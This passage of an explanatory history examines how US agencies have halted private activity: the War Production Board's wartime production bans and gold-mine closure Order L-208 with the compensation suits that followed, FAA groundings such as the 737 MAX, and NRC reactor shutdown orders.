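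Removing the machinery made the order largely self-enforcing. Factories melted down half-finished parts and stripped out their conveyors, so by the summer of 1942 a carmaker would have had to rebuild its production line to break the order. Civilian car production did not resume until 1945.

### Radios, refrigerators and the rest

The Board went on to end production of other consumer goods, usually by cutting output first and stopping it some weeks later. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942), a trade newsletter, reported a sharp three-month cut to its readers in the radio industry early in January. *Year in review*, a chronology of 1942, dates the order to halve radio output to 24 January and adds that the industry was to take on a $2 billion military programme. The Office for Emergency Management announced in February that typewriter makers would switch to making guns and ammunition.

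| Product | Early steps | End of civilian production |
|---|---|---|
| Radios and phonographs | Output halved for three months from 24 January 1942 | 22 April 1942 |
| Household mechanical refrigerators | Existing limits amended, 3 March 1942 | 30 April 1942 |
| Washing machines and ironers | February quotas carried into March; new order published 17 March 1942 | 15 May 1942 |
| Typewriters | Move to guns and ammunition announced in early February 1942 | During 1942, for most makers |

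These industries got more warning than the carmakers, whose notice ran from 20 January to 1 February. Most of them, like the carmakers, had military work to switch to. In October the Board used a limitation order to close the gold mines, which had no military work to replace mining.

### Suspension orders and *Steuart v. Bowles*

Smaller firms were more likely to escape notice, and the Board dealt with those it caught through suspension orders. Each order named one company that the Board had found in violation, and typically cut off its priority help or allocated materials for a fixed period. The Federal Register for 15 May 1942 lists two, against the Ruby Dental Manufacturing Company and the Paine Heating and Tile Company. Judging by their names, neither seems to have been a large company.

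Congress had provided for fines, prison and injunctions but had not mentioned suspension, so firms began to argue that the agencies had invented a punishment. The case that settled the question involved the Office of Price Administration, the rationing agency, which was using the same section 2(a) power. L. P. Steuart & Bro., a fuel oil dealer in Washington, had obtained large quantities of oil without handing over ration coupons, delivered thousands of gallons without collecting them, and failed to keep proper records. The agency barred it from receiving oil for resale for about a year.

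In *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the bar. Justice William Douglas agreed that only Congress may create penalties and that an agency cannot add to them. But he reasoned that a dealer who ignores the coupons distributes scarce oil badly, and that the power to allocate oil must include the power to send it through someone else. He compared this to taking materials from a wasteful factory and giving them to an efficient one. A suspension for reasons unrelated to distribution would have been a different case.

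This left the agencies with most of the power they wanted. They could quickly cut off a firm for misusing a scarce material, without a criminal trial, provided they could explain the cut-off as a decision about supply. Allocation and punishment differed little in practice, since Steuart would have lost the same year's oil if the agency had meant to punish it.

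## Closing one industry outright: Order L-208 and the gold mines

Unlike Steuart, which lost its oil for breaking the rationing rules, the gold mines that the War Production Board closed in October 1942 had broken no rules. Their shafts and mills were useful only for producing gold. In *Order L-208*, the mining historian Gage McKinney describes gold mining as the only American industry that the government ordered to close during the war.

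### Last in line for machinery

Officials had decided well before then that the country did not need more gold. When mine owners later sued, the judges quoted much of the internal correspondence in their findings of fact in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*. Late in 1941 Donald Nelson asked other departments for their views. The Treasury replied that domestic gold production served no military purpose. The chairman of the Federal Reserve added that the national stock was already redundant and that increasing it would feed inflation. Nelson had noted that people thought the industry unnecessary "to the point of jocularity", but he also estimated that it used at most $7 million of new equipment a year, which made it a minor issue for the supply of scarce materials.

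The gold mines then lost priority for supplies. A priority order of September 1941 gave most mines a fair rating but excluded placer mines, which wash gold from river deposits and produce nothing else. On 2 March 1942 the Board withdrew the serial number needed to use the rating from any mine that earned more than 30 per cent of its income from gold and silver. More than two hundred gold mines never got their serial numbers back. They could still apply for supplies under the lowest rating, but had little hope of getting a drill or a spare part.

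Cutting off supplies did not close mines that already had large stocks. Homestake, in South Dakota's Black Hills, was the country's largest gold producer. It had its own timber, coal and electricity, and enough of nearly everything else to last until the summer of 1945. The main exception was dynamite, which the government did not restrict. Central Eureka, in California, had supplies for two or three years. Garfield had faced the same problem in 1918, when he forbade factories to burn the coal already in their yards.

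### Copper miners

In February 1942 an official proposed closing the gold mines to save materials, and the Board rejected the idea. It came back that summer because of a labor shortage. Copper output fell from 95,000 tons in June to 90,000 in July, and the copper, lead and zinc mines had lost 6,000 miners within a few months. Some had gone into the army and many to the coast, where shipyards paid an average of $53.30 a week against $37.28 in the mines. The gold mines employed the last large group of skilled underground miners.

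Nobody in the government had the power to order a civilian from one job to another. In July the general counsel of the War Manpower Commission, which oversaw the supply of labour, conceded that the commission could not move the gold miners directly. He asked his staff whether the Board could do so by denying the mines critical materials until they had to close. In September R. J. Lund's branch drafted an order. Lund wrote that the order was meant to free miners, and that the Board could achieve this "only through its authority to control materials".

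Using 1941 figures, Lund put the workforce of the larger gold mines at 12,400. The owners said most of them had already left. Wilbur Nelson, the geologist who ran the Board's Mining Branch, collected new figures from the companies in early October and found only 3,270 workers. Of these, 896 were hard-rock miners or the labourers who shovelled broken rock for them, and about 300 of the 896 would have to stay to keep the closed mines safe. That left about 600 people for the copper mines, if all of them agreed to go. Wilbur Nelson had warned in August that they would not, since copper miners were leaving for the coast.

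McKinney reports that after a five-hour meeting with the owners on 1 October, Wilbur Nelson promised a new draft that would give the mines six months to close. But on 6 October General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply, told the Board that the army was releasing 4,000 soldiers to work in copper mines and that it would be inexcusable to let gold mining continue meanwhile. People in the room remembered this as "almost an ultimatum". The Board discussed gold for fifteen to thirty minutes and decided to close the mines.

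### What the order required

Limitation Order L-208 came out on 8 October over the signature of Ernest Kanzler, who had managed the car industry's conversion. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), printed its full text. It set three deadlines:

- From 8 October, owners had to do everything necessary to close their mines "in the shortest possible time".
- After 7 days, they could not use any material, facility or equipment to break new ore or start new work.
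- After 60 days, they could not bring up ore or do anything else beyond the minimum upkeep of buildings, machinery and tunnels.

The order exempted underground mines that had produced 1,200 tons of ore or less in 1941, as long as they kept to 100 tons a month, and there was a similar exemption for small placer mines. Mines that still held serial numbers, which produced useful amounts of other metals or a silica-rich ore that smelters needed, could also keep operating. As under other limitation orders by then, owners could appeal by letter and wilful violation was a crime. The Board's usual threat to cut off a violator's materials was weak against mines that could hardly get any.

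Morris Creditor, an assistant to Donald Nelson, had advised that if the aim was to move miners, the preamble should admit it. The published preamble cited only a shortage of critical materials, which the Board had power over. A separate directive from the War Manpower Commission covered labour. Employers in Alaska and west of the Mississippi could hire former gold workers only on referral from the United States Employment Service, which was to send these workers to copper and similar mines except in cases such as undue hardship.

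The Board soon amended the order. From 19 November 1942 owners needed permission to sell listed types of machinery and had to file an inventory showing what they would sell or rent. From 31 August 1943 they no longer needed permission to sell to buyers with certain priority ratings. The Board revoked the order on 30 June 1945, about seven weeks after Germany surrendered. McKinney writes that military planners had opposed an earlier end because they thought a return to gold mining would suggest the country's resolve was weakening.

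### Compliance under protest

The large mines obeyed. Homestake stopped breaking ore on 15 October, the last day allowed, and began laying off miners. Idaho Maryland, the second-largest producer, closed its California workings the same day under threat of prosecution. Alaska-Pacific, which had won several extensions because its ore also contained tungsten, shut in August 1943 and reserved its legal rights in a letter of "express protest".

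An owner who defied the Board would have had trouble selling the gold. McKinney notes that Idaho Maryland's only customer was the United States Mint in San Francisco. Owners also faced questions about their patriotism. When Errol MacBoyle, who owned Idaho Maryland, went to Washington in the spring to argue for the mines, an officer asked him whether he wanted to win the war. Owners fought the order through Congress instead, and in May 1943 thirty senators asked the Board to rescind it. They could fairly complain that American machinery was still going to gold mines abroad, including those in South Africa, which were helping to keep Britain solvent.

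Appeals weakened the order. Homestake was allowed to use up to 60 people to bring up and mill ore it had already broken, which kept part of the mine working until the end of May 1943. In Nevada, Consolidated Chollar got permission to reprocess old waste, then to resume open-pit mining, and never had to close. According to the National Park Service's history of Alaskan mining, in 1943 the Board let placer crews of seven or fewer continue with workers who were too old or otherwise unfit for war jobs.

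### About a hundred miners

A May 1944 report by the Board's staff found that no more than 100 gold workers had moved to other mines and stayed for a year. Wilbur Nelson put the number placed in such mines at 497, and the War Manpower Commission put it at 1,156, but those figures count everyone who was sent, including many who did not stay. Homestake supplied 178 workers to the Anaconda copper mine in Montana, about 500 miles away, and more than 100 left within the year. Another 51 went to a molybdenum mine in Colorado, where six lasted a year. The Supreme Court later called the number of transfers "disappointingly small".

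The Board's staff thought that most of the others had probably found work more useful to the war than gold mining, in shipyards, aircraft plants, farming or lumber. Gustav Peck, a labour adviser who had questioned the order, argued in 1943 against lifting it because hundreds of people would then leave war jobs and go home. The closure may also have made it easier for the army to release its 4,000 soldiers, although McKinney says only a tenth of them had ever worked underground. The order was still a poor way to produce copper, because miners were leaving copper over low pay, poor conditions and the draft, and closing gold mines changed none of these. Within a month of the order, the army finished a construction project in Colorado, twenty miles from a copper mine that was short of workers. Many of the 7,000 people it let go had mining experience, but few went to the mine.

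The economic losses were concentrated in a few places. In Lead, South Dakota, and the towns around it, more than 750 houses and flats and 36 business premises stood empty. South Dakota lost about $1 million a year in taxes from Homestake, roughly a tenth of the state's revenue.

### The mines that never reopened

A closed mine deteriorates faster than a closed factory. Idaho Maryland spent $75,000 a month on upkeep while the surrounding rock swelled and crushed its timbers. In May 1944 the Board let it restart with up to 200 workers, all over forty, but the mine was too damaged to produce even the 7,800 tons a month it was allowed. (McKinney dates this to 1943, but the newspaper reports he cites are from March 1944.) The popular history column Offbeat Oregon describes equipment that had rusted or been stolen by 1945, and collapsed workings.

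McKinney concludes that most gold mines were too damaged ever to reopen fully, but he does not attribute the whole decline to the order. The government had fixed the price of gold at $35 an ounce in 1934 and kept it there as wages and material costs rose after the war, which he thinks did more than the shutdown to ruin Idaho Maryland. Thompson, in *New Gold Fever Spurs Reopening of Big Calif. Mine*, likewise attributes the closure of California's last great mines to poor profits after the war. Homestake, which had the largest stores and some of the newest equipment, reopened the day after the revocation and was still running in 1956.

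Some mines were already failing before October 1942. Idaho Maryland's workforce had fallen from more than 800 to 212 in ten months. Pinkham, in *California Gold Mining Industry Joins List of War Casualties*, a United Press report from that September, expected Central Eureka to close on 1 October, but the court later found that the mine was working at a profit on 8 October. The order probably destroyed some viable mines and closed others that would soon have failed anyway, and nobody has separated the two groups precisely.

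### The owners sue

No owner sued until 1950. That year the U.S. Court of Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government, dismissed the first claim in *Oro Fina Consolidated Mines v. United States*. It agreed with the government that the losses came from a lawful wartime regulation. Many other owners then gave up and let the six-year time limit expire, but three companies, including Homestake, sued shortly before the deadline. In May 1952 the court let their claims proceed in *Idaho Maryland Mines Corp. v. United States* because they had explained in detail why they thought the order was arbitrary.

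That was unfair to the owners whom the first ruling had discouraged. Within two weeks Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada introduced a bill to reopen the court to them. It became law on 14 July 1952 and gave every owner one year to sue, even if the time limit had passed.

On 20 February 1956, the U.S. Court of Claims held by three votes to two in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* that the order was a taking and that six companies deserved payment. Judge Littleton argued that the Board had not really allocated anything. In an earlier case, the Board had made a paper company deliver its pulpwood to other users, and the mill had closed for lack of wood. The court had refused compensation because the Board had wanted the wood and the closure was a side effect. Littleton reasoned that L-208 was different because closing the mines was its whole purpose, and no mine had to give up or set aside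 equipment for anyone else.

The Board restricted sales of the mines' machinery six weeks after issuing the order, so Littleton was wrong to describe the order as unchanged until 1945 and owners as free to sell to anybody. But he was right that the government never requisitioned the equipment, and that the people who wrote the order wanted the miners' labor.

The court turned down three other companies. One had shut in August 1942, before the order existed, and Consolidated Chollar had never had to close. The third, Oro Fino, had brought the first suit, but it had taken over the mine's lease in 1950 and could not legally buy someone else's claim against the government.

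### Forbidding mining, or forbidding the use of a drill

One clause of the order required owners to close their mines, and two others barred them from using any material, facility or equipment to operate them. Chief Judge Jones, dissenting in 1956, thought only the bans on use were legal, because the statute let the president allocate scarce materials and facilities but not shut a business. But since nobody can mine underground without drills, rails and hoists, those bans would have closed the mines by themselves. Jones therefore treated the closing clause as surplus wording that had caused the owners no loss.

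Judge Laramore, the other dissenter, agreed that the president could not close a business directly. But he reasoned that the government does not have to pay for what its officials do without authority, so the owners should have asked for an injunction. Jones doubted that an injunction would have helped. A company that sought one in 1942 would have seemed to be obstructing the war, and even if it had won, the ban on using materials would still have kept its mine shut.

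As a result, the more clearly the owners showed that the Board had exceeded its powers, the weaker their claim to compensation became. Littleton avoided this problem by finding that the Board also had powers to requisition property for the war, and that these covered what it had done.

| What the order forbade | Court of Claims majority | Jones, dissenting | Supreme Court majority |
|---|---|---|---|
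| Buying new machinery and supplies | Lawful, no payment | Lawful, no payment | Lawful, no payment |
| Using supplies the mine already owned | A taking, payment due | Lawful, no payment | Lawful, no payment |
| Operating the mine | A taking, payment due | Beyond the statute, but no payment | Lawful, no payment |

A government that controls an essential input, as Garfield controlled fuel, can therefore close businesses without a specific power to do so, provided the courts accept that its control extends to stock the owners have already bought. The statute covered only things that defence needs had made scarce. On Jones's reasoning, a mine that could work without scarce materials could have stayed open. No large gold mine could work without them, but an industry that ran on plentiful supplies would have been much harder to shut this way.

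### The Supreme Court, 1958

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 16 June 1958 by seven votes to two. Justice Harold Burton first held that the 1952 Act, which some owners read as an instruction to pay them, had only lifted the time limit. He found it hard to believe that Congress would have conceded liability without any opposition when the government estimated its exposure at $30 million to $60 million. That would have been $300,000 to $600,000 for each of the 100 miners the Board counted as lasting transfers, although the count leaves out everyone who went into other war work.

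On the main question, Burton gave three reasons. The government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and it did not need the gold. The restriction was temporary. It was also imposed in wartime, when he considered such economic losses "insignificant" beside the loss of life and freedom that war demands without compensation. He thought the wording of the closing clause did not matter, because a ban on using the equipment would obviously have closed the mines too. He also thought the Board could reasonably expect owners with idle machinery to sell it to mines that could use it, and could lawfully consider the effect on labour, since it had not forced any miner to move.

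Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented without deciding whether there had been a taking. He found the 1952 Act ambiguous and wanted the Court of Claims to interpret it before any court ruled on the constitutional question.

Justice John Marshall Harlan would have required the government to compensate the owners. The lower court had found that moving miners was the dominant reason for the order, and he read its findings to mean that it was the only one. He reasoned that the government had got everything it wanted from the mines, because they were idle and their workers had been released. If officials had taken possession of the mines to keep them idle, the government would have had to pay, as it had after seizing a coal mine during the same war. Harlan did not think compensation should depend on whether officials had physically occupied the site. He also distinguished the wartime liquor ban that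 the Court had upheld in *Hamilton*, because Congress itself had passed that ban and had given distillers seven months to sell their stock.

Burton and Harlan both said that form should not decide the case. Burton compared a closed mine to one that could not use its drills, for which nobody would expect payment, while Harlan compared it to one the government had rented and left empty. Burton's comparison fits the order's text better, but Harlan's fits what the officials were trying to do. The companies received no compensation for nearly three years of closure.

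## Suspending approval to fly: the 737 MAX and other aircraft groundings

An airline told to stop flying an aircraft has a much weaker argument than the mine owners, who could argue that no statute let the War Production Board close a business. Nobody may fly a civil aircraft in the United States without the government's approval, so an order to stop flying withdraws a permission that the operator always knew it needed. The FAA approves each design by issuing a type certificate, then issues an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to that design. The airline and its pilots need certificates as well.

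The threshold for the FAA to issue emergency orders without notice is also low. Under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), as printed in FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 46105*, the Administrator need only be "of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and that it requires immediate action, and does not have to prove that the aircraft is dangerous. The FAA must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency and give it priority when practicable.

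### The order of 13 March 2019

Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting Administrator, used this power three days after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes into a flight, killing all 157 people aboard. Another MAX, flown by Lion Air, had crashed into the Java Sea the previous October, killing 189. Elwell found that the two versions of the MAX, the 737-8 and 737-9, had nearly identical designs. He also found that new information from the Ethiopian wreckage, together with refined satellite tracking, showed "some similarities" between the crashes. He concluded that these warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause", but did not find that the aircraft had a defect.

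The FAA's order barred American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and barred everyone, including foreign airlines, from flying it in the United States. It took effect immediately for parked aircraft. Aircraft already in the air, about three dozen according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, could land as planned but not take off again, so their pilots did not have to make emergency diversions.

That rule would have stranded aircraft wherever they landed, so the FAA could also issue special permits to fly them without passengers to a storage or repair base. Boeing could get permits for production test flights and experimental certificates to try out design changes, which it needed to show that a repair worked.

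Operators faced penalties, and pilots and other crew could be fined up to $1,466 a flight or lose their licences. The order did not specify the size of the fine for a large airline. The government could also ask a federal district court to enforce the order.

Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals, either in Washington or in their home circuit, to review the order. An order stays in force during review unless the court suspends it, and the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Elwell had found only some similarities between the two crashes and the possibility of a shared cause, so a challenger would have had few factual claims to disprove.

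The order had no end date and set no conditions for Boeing to meet. It was to last until the Administrator decided that the emergency no longer required it.

### From "no basis" to a ban

The Ethiopian aircraft crashed on a Sunday. Within 48 hours the European Union, Britain, China and Australia had banned the MAX, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*. On Tuesday Elwell said the FAA's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and gave the agency "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

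In the United States, the largest flight attendants' union and senators of both parties, including Mitt Romney and Elizabeth Warren, wanted the aircraft grounded. But the head of Southwest's pilots' union backed the airline's confidence in the MAX, and a representative of United's pilots said they had flown the 737-9 for 23,000 hours without data suggesting a problem.

The Transportation Department's inspector general revealed in April 2023 that some of the FAA's own engineers had disagreed too. They worked in the Seattle office that oversees Boeing, and had recommended a grounding while the investigation continued because they saw similarities between the crashes. On the Tuesday of Elwell's statement, one engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* (Shepardson, 2023)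 quotes an official as saying this implied a 25 per cent chance of an accident within 60 days. At a constant daily risk, that is about a 1.4 per cent chance over the three days the FAA waited, and the foreign bans would have reduced it. The engineer never finished the analysis and managers never reviewed it, because detailed flight data was lacking.

Canada grounded the MAX on Wednesday morning, citing new information that linked the crashes. That afternoon President Donald Trump announced an American grounding from the White House, and the FAA's order followed. Boeing said it still had "full confidence" in the aircraft, but it also recommended the grounding, partly to "reassure the flying public" (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). Southwest took its 34 MAX aircraft out of service immediately, and American, which had 24, began rebooking passengers.

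### Evidence or pressure

The FAA attributed its reversal to evidence that investigators had collected at the crash site and analysed that day, and to satellite data it had received that morning. There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Trump, not the agency, announced the reversal, and by then the United States was the last major user still flying the MAX. The Seattle engineers had also been saying something close to the finding of a possible shared cause before the new data arrived.

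However, the inspector general's office read the FAA's emails from 10 to 13 March and found that they supported the agency's account. The FAA had received preliminary flight data on Monday, but it was too raw to compare with the detailed record of the Lion Air crash. Officials were also hearing that the Ethiopian aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS was not involved. MCAS, the flight-control software that investigators suspected in the first crash, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Wednesday's evidence from the wreckage concerned the aircraft's configuration just after takeoff, so it directly addressed the officials' main reason for doubt.

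Reporters read the inspector general's findings differently. Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, describes the delay as managers overruling their staff. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* says officials were waiting for data they could interpret. Both can be true, since managers could have rejected their staff's recommendation in order to wait for the data.

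The new evidence explains why the FAA acted on Wednesday better than outside pressure does. Foreign bans had mounted for two days without changing the agency's position, and officials complained that other regulators were acting before they had data linking the crashes. Canada's decision that morning suggests that its regulator also found the new information persuasive. But pressure probably affected how much evidence the FAA needed, since officials had wanted data linking the crashes on Tuesday and acted on a possible link a day later. The agency probably could not have held out much longer after the president and Boeing had both called for a grounding.

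The law would have let Elwell ground the MAX on Sunday, but the FAA usually waited for more detailed data than the statute required. The inspector general concluded that the delay was consistent with this practice but called the agency's processes outdated. The first of the seven recommendations that HSToday lists is that the FAA should document how it makes urgent safety decisions such as a grounding.

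### How the grounding ended

The MAX stayed grounded for twenty months, until 18 November 2020, while the FAA worked out most of the conditions for its return.

Investigators and regulators first identified seven safety issues behind the two crashes. The main one was that the MCAS software could act on data from only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had required airlines only to add instructions for this situation to the flight manual.

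The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows the sequence of steps required before the aircraft could return to service. Boeing submitted new software, which the agency tested for failures between 2019 and August 2020. Crews from four airlines tried it in December 2019. Certification flights followed in the summer of 2020, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the pilot training that September. Steve Dickson, by then the FAA Administrator, took the training and flew the aircraft for two hours. A panel that included members from NASA and the Air Force, none of them involved in the original approval, reviewed Boeing's changes. The FAA also decided for itself whether the changes met its rules, instead of delegating that work to Boeing.

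On 18 November Dickson signed a rescission of the 2019 order, which divided the aircraft into three groups:

- New aircraft, which Boeing had not yet received certificates for, could fly once the FAA had certified them. FAA staff would inspect each one in person.
- Foreign-registered aircraft could enter American airspace again immediately, but the FAA could restrict them if their own governments did not require the new design or an equally safe alternative.
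- American aircraft certified before the grounding remained under the order until 20 November, when an airworthiness directive replaced it.

An airworthiness directive is a rule that requires owners to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the following work on each existing MAX before it could carry passengers again:

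- install new flight-control software and new cockpit display software
- revise the flight manual
- separate certain wires leading to the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moves
- test the angle-of-attack sensors
- make a test flight

Airlines also had to complete maintenance and give their pilots new training, including time in a full flight simulator, under FAA-approved programmes. The rescission ended the fleet-wide ban, but each aircraft stayed grounded until its owner had done the required work.

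The new software compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can act only once for each high reading, and never too strongly for the pilot to control the nose with the control column alone.

The FAA received about 230 comments on its proposed directive. Several commenters wanted MCAS removed, and many, including families of the people killed in Ethiopia, wanted it to use at least three sensor readings. With two, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. A third would let it discard the reading that doesn't match and keep working. The FAA answered that MCAS did not need to keep working, so switching it off was a safe response to a faulty sensor. The system makes the controls feel heavier at steep angles that an airliner should never reach in normal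 flight, and the agency's tests showed that pilots could fly and land safely without it.

Because the FAA would lift the grounding only once its conditions were met, Boeing had strong reason to cooperate but no way to make the agency hurry. The FAA published its proposed directive in August 2020, almost seventeen months after the order, although the statute requires it to begin a proceeding immediately. Shepardson puts the cost to Boeing, which also had to compensate airlines, at more than $20 billion.

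### Four other groundings

The FAA has grounded other aircraft types in much the same way. In 1979 it suspended the DC-10's type certificate. In the three later cases it used an emergency airworthiness directive, which binds operators as soon as they receive it. Such a directive requires the FAA to identify an unsafe condition. In March 2019 the FAA only suspected one, which is probably why it used an emergency order of prohibition for the MAX.

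| Aircraft | Trigger | Instrument | Lead time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | Crash of American Airlines flight 191 | Suspension of type certificate | None | About a month |
| 787, 2013 | Battery failures on two aircraft | Emergency airworthiness directive | None | Just over three months |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes | Emergency order of prohibition | None, except to finish a flight | Twenty months |
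| 737-9, January 2024 | A panel blew out of the cabin wall in flight | Emergency airworthiness directive | None | Under three weeks, until the FAA approved an inspection procedure |
| MD-11, November 2025 | Crash of a UPS cargo aircraft | Emergency airworthiness directive | None, though UPS and FedEx had already stopped | Six months |

The length of each grounding depended largely on how hard the fault was to find and fix. Investigators traced the DC-10 crash to a faulty maintenance procedure, and that finding cleared the design. The 787's operators had to show that its lithium-ion batteries were safe, and the FAA took more than three months to approve a modified battery system.

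The 737-9 had a much simpler problem, which involved the door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) barred affected aircraft from flying until operators had inspected them and corrected any faults. The agency had already sent the emergency version to every American owner and operator it knew of, which was much easier than Garfield's attempt to telegraph thousands of factories. On 24 January, the FAA approved the inspection procedure for the 171 grounded aircraft but refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX, so Boeing had to satisfy the agency about its factories as well as the panels.

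On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 crashed shortly after takeoff in Louisville, Kentucky, killing 15 people. UPS and FedEx voluntarily grounded their MD-11s before the FAA issued its grounding directive that Saturday (Michigan Public, 2025). The type made up a small share of each company's fleet, so most of their aircraft could keep flying, although analysts warned of delays to holiday deliveries.

Early investigation found metal fatigue in a pylon, the structure that attaches an engine to the wing. UPS retired its MD-11s in January 2026, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights*, so the halt became permanent for its fleet, though no order required this. FedEx waited for a repair and thought the wait could cost it as much as $175 million. Morgan McGarvey, the congressman for Louisville, urged the FAA to ground the type permanently, writing that it had "clear authority" to do so.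 The agency instead approved Boeing's procedure for inspecting and reinforcing the pylons, and FedEx resumed flights on 10 May.

Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reports that most of FedEx's 29 MD-11s were back in service by 30 September. In late November one of them overran a runway at Miami International Airport, and federal investigators are examining why. FedEx plans to retire the type by 2032.

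## Ordering reactors to shut down: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A nuclear reactor, like an airliner, needs a federal agency's approval to operate. The FAA has grounded whole fleets within days of an accident, but the NRC has seldom ordered a reactor to stop. In November 2001 the NRC had an order ready to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but it instead agreed with the owner on a later shutdown date.

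### Licences, orders and letters

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC may license a reactor only if it will not endanger public health and safety. NRC regulations require "reasonable assurance" of this, and the courts have agreed that the Act does not require certainty. *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that the NRC can also shut down a plant that poses an undue risk.

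The NRC can shut down a reactor by issuing an order that modifies, suspends or revokes its licence, and the order can take effect before any hearing. An order to show cause requires the owner to explain why the reactor should not be shut down, and the NRC can require a shutdown while it waits for the answer.

Each licence also contains technical specifications, operating limits that require the owner to shut the reactor down in certain conditions without waiting for an order. Davis-Besse's licence, for example, allowed no leaks through the pressure boundary, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water.

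For many other problems the NRC has relied on confirmatory action letters, which its regional offices send once an owner has proposed a remedy. In a letter to GAO, the NRC (1987) estimated that it had sent 150 to 200 of them to operating reactors since the start of 1981. The letters were not legally enforceable, but the NRC wrote that "compliance was not a problem", because owners knew that an order could quickly follow.

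Over the same period the NRC issued 500 to 600 orders, most of them sent to many plants at once about a shared safety issue. Very few required a shutdown. The NRC said that owners generally shut down voluntarily once they understood how serious a problem was, but GAO's case histories are less reassuring.

### Five reactors and a faulty calculation, March 1979

In late 1978, engineers at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania rechecked some pipes and got very different results from those of the computer program used to design them. The program had wrongly combined the loads from an earthquake, which shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically at once. It calculated the effect of each motion separately, then added the two with their plus and minus signs, so loads in opposite directions offset each other. If one motion put a load of +10 on a pipe and the other a load of −8, the program calculated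 a combined load of 2. NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for Beaver Valley gives two acceptable methods. One adds the sizes of the loads, which gives 18 in this example, and the other takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 13.

The owners of Beaver Valley 1 explained this to NRC staff on 8 March 1979 and shut the reactor down the next day. Stone and Webster, the engineering firm that designed the plant, confirmed that it had used the same program elsewhere. On 13 March Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor office, ordered five reactors shut: Beaver Valley 1, Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia, FitzPatrick in New York and Maine Yankee. Denton (1979) gave Surry 1 forty-eight hours to reach cold shutdown, in which the reactor is off and its cooling water is below boiling point. Beaver Valley 1 was already shut, as was Surry 2 for repairs, so the orders stopped at most three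 running reactors.

Denton acted on a possible weakness in the pipes that no earthquake had tested. He concluded that the error could affect enough pipes for an earthquake to disable the backup safety systems along with the main ones. The reactors could restart once their owners had recalculated the loads and strengthened any pipes that needed it. Maine Yankee, where the error turned out to affect only 19 runs of pipe, got permission to restart in May. Beaver Valley, FitzPatrick and Surry 1 followed in August.

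By October the NRC had found the same error at twenty other licensed reactors, according to the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, and had ordered none of them to shut. The error affected only a few pipes at most of these reactors, but it was extensive at both Brunswick reactors in North Carolina, which the owner shut voluntarily, and at Salem 1 in New Jersey, where the NRC issued an "immediate action letter". The NRC therefore responded to much the same fault with an order at some reactors, a letter at another and neither at others.

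Senator Hart also wanted to know why the NRC had shut down five reactors over a calculation but had let some reactors of the Three Mile Island type keep running after the accident there on 28 March. The NRC answered that one earthquake could break both the cooling system and the emergency system meant to replace it, whereas a repeat of Three Mile Island needed several failures in a particular order, which it thought unlikely within a few weeks. Commissioner Peter Bradford reserved judgment, and a later review led to temporary shutdowns at all the other reactors by the same builder.

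Denton had estimated the yearly chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed to withstand at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Over three months that is at most about 1 in 4,000, though the NRC warned that expert estimates could differ more than tenfold. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues in the blog post *without regard to economic and social* that no sensible comparison of costs and benefits would have closed the plants. He estimates that replacement oil cost about $350 million, which is too high because he includes Surry 2, a plant that was not running anyway. His criticism of the NRC's method is better supported. He quotes its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, joking at a Senate hearing that the shutdown would cost consumers "an arm and a leg", and reports that Hendrie had not tried to calculate the cost because the NRC's job was safety.

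### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office heard that operators at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC ordered the plant shut. According to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), which warned other plants about the case, the order gave the owner 36 hours to shut down Unit 3; Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. Investigators had found that control room staff, especially on the night shift, had slept or neglected their duties at times over at least the previous five months, and that managers either knew and tolerated it or should have known.

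The order was based on staff behaviour, not on any fault in the machinery. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* quotes Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director, as writing that the company had been unable to correct this behaviour and that the NRC therefore lacked "reasonable assurance" of safe operation. The NRC uses the same standard to grant a licence, and Stello did not need to show that an accident was likely. The NRC had earlier been less strict. GAO notes that the NRC did not order a shutdown after an inspector saw a worker asleep in the control room in June 1985.

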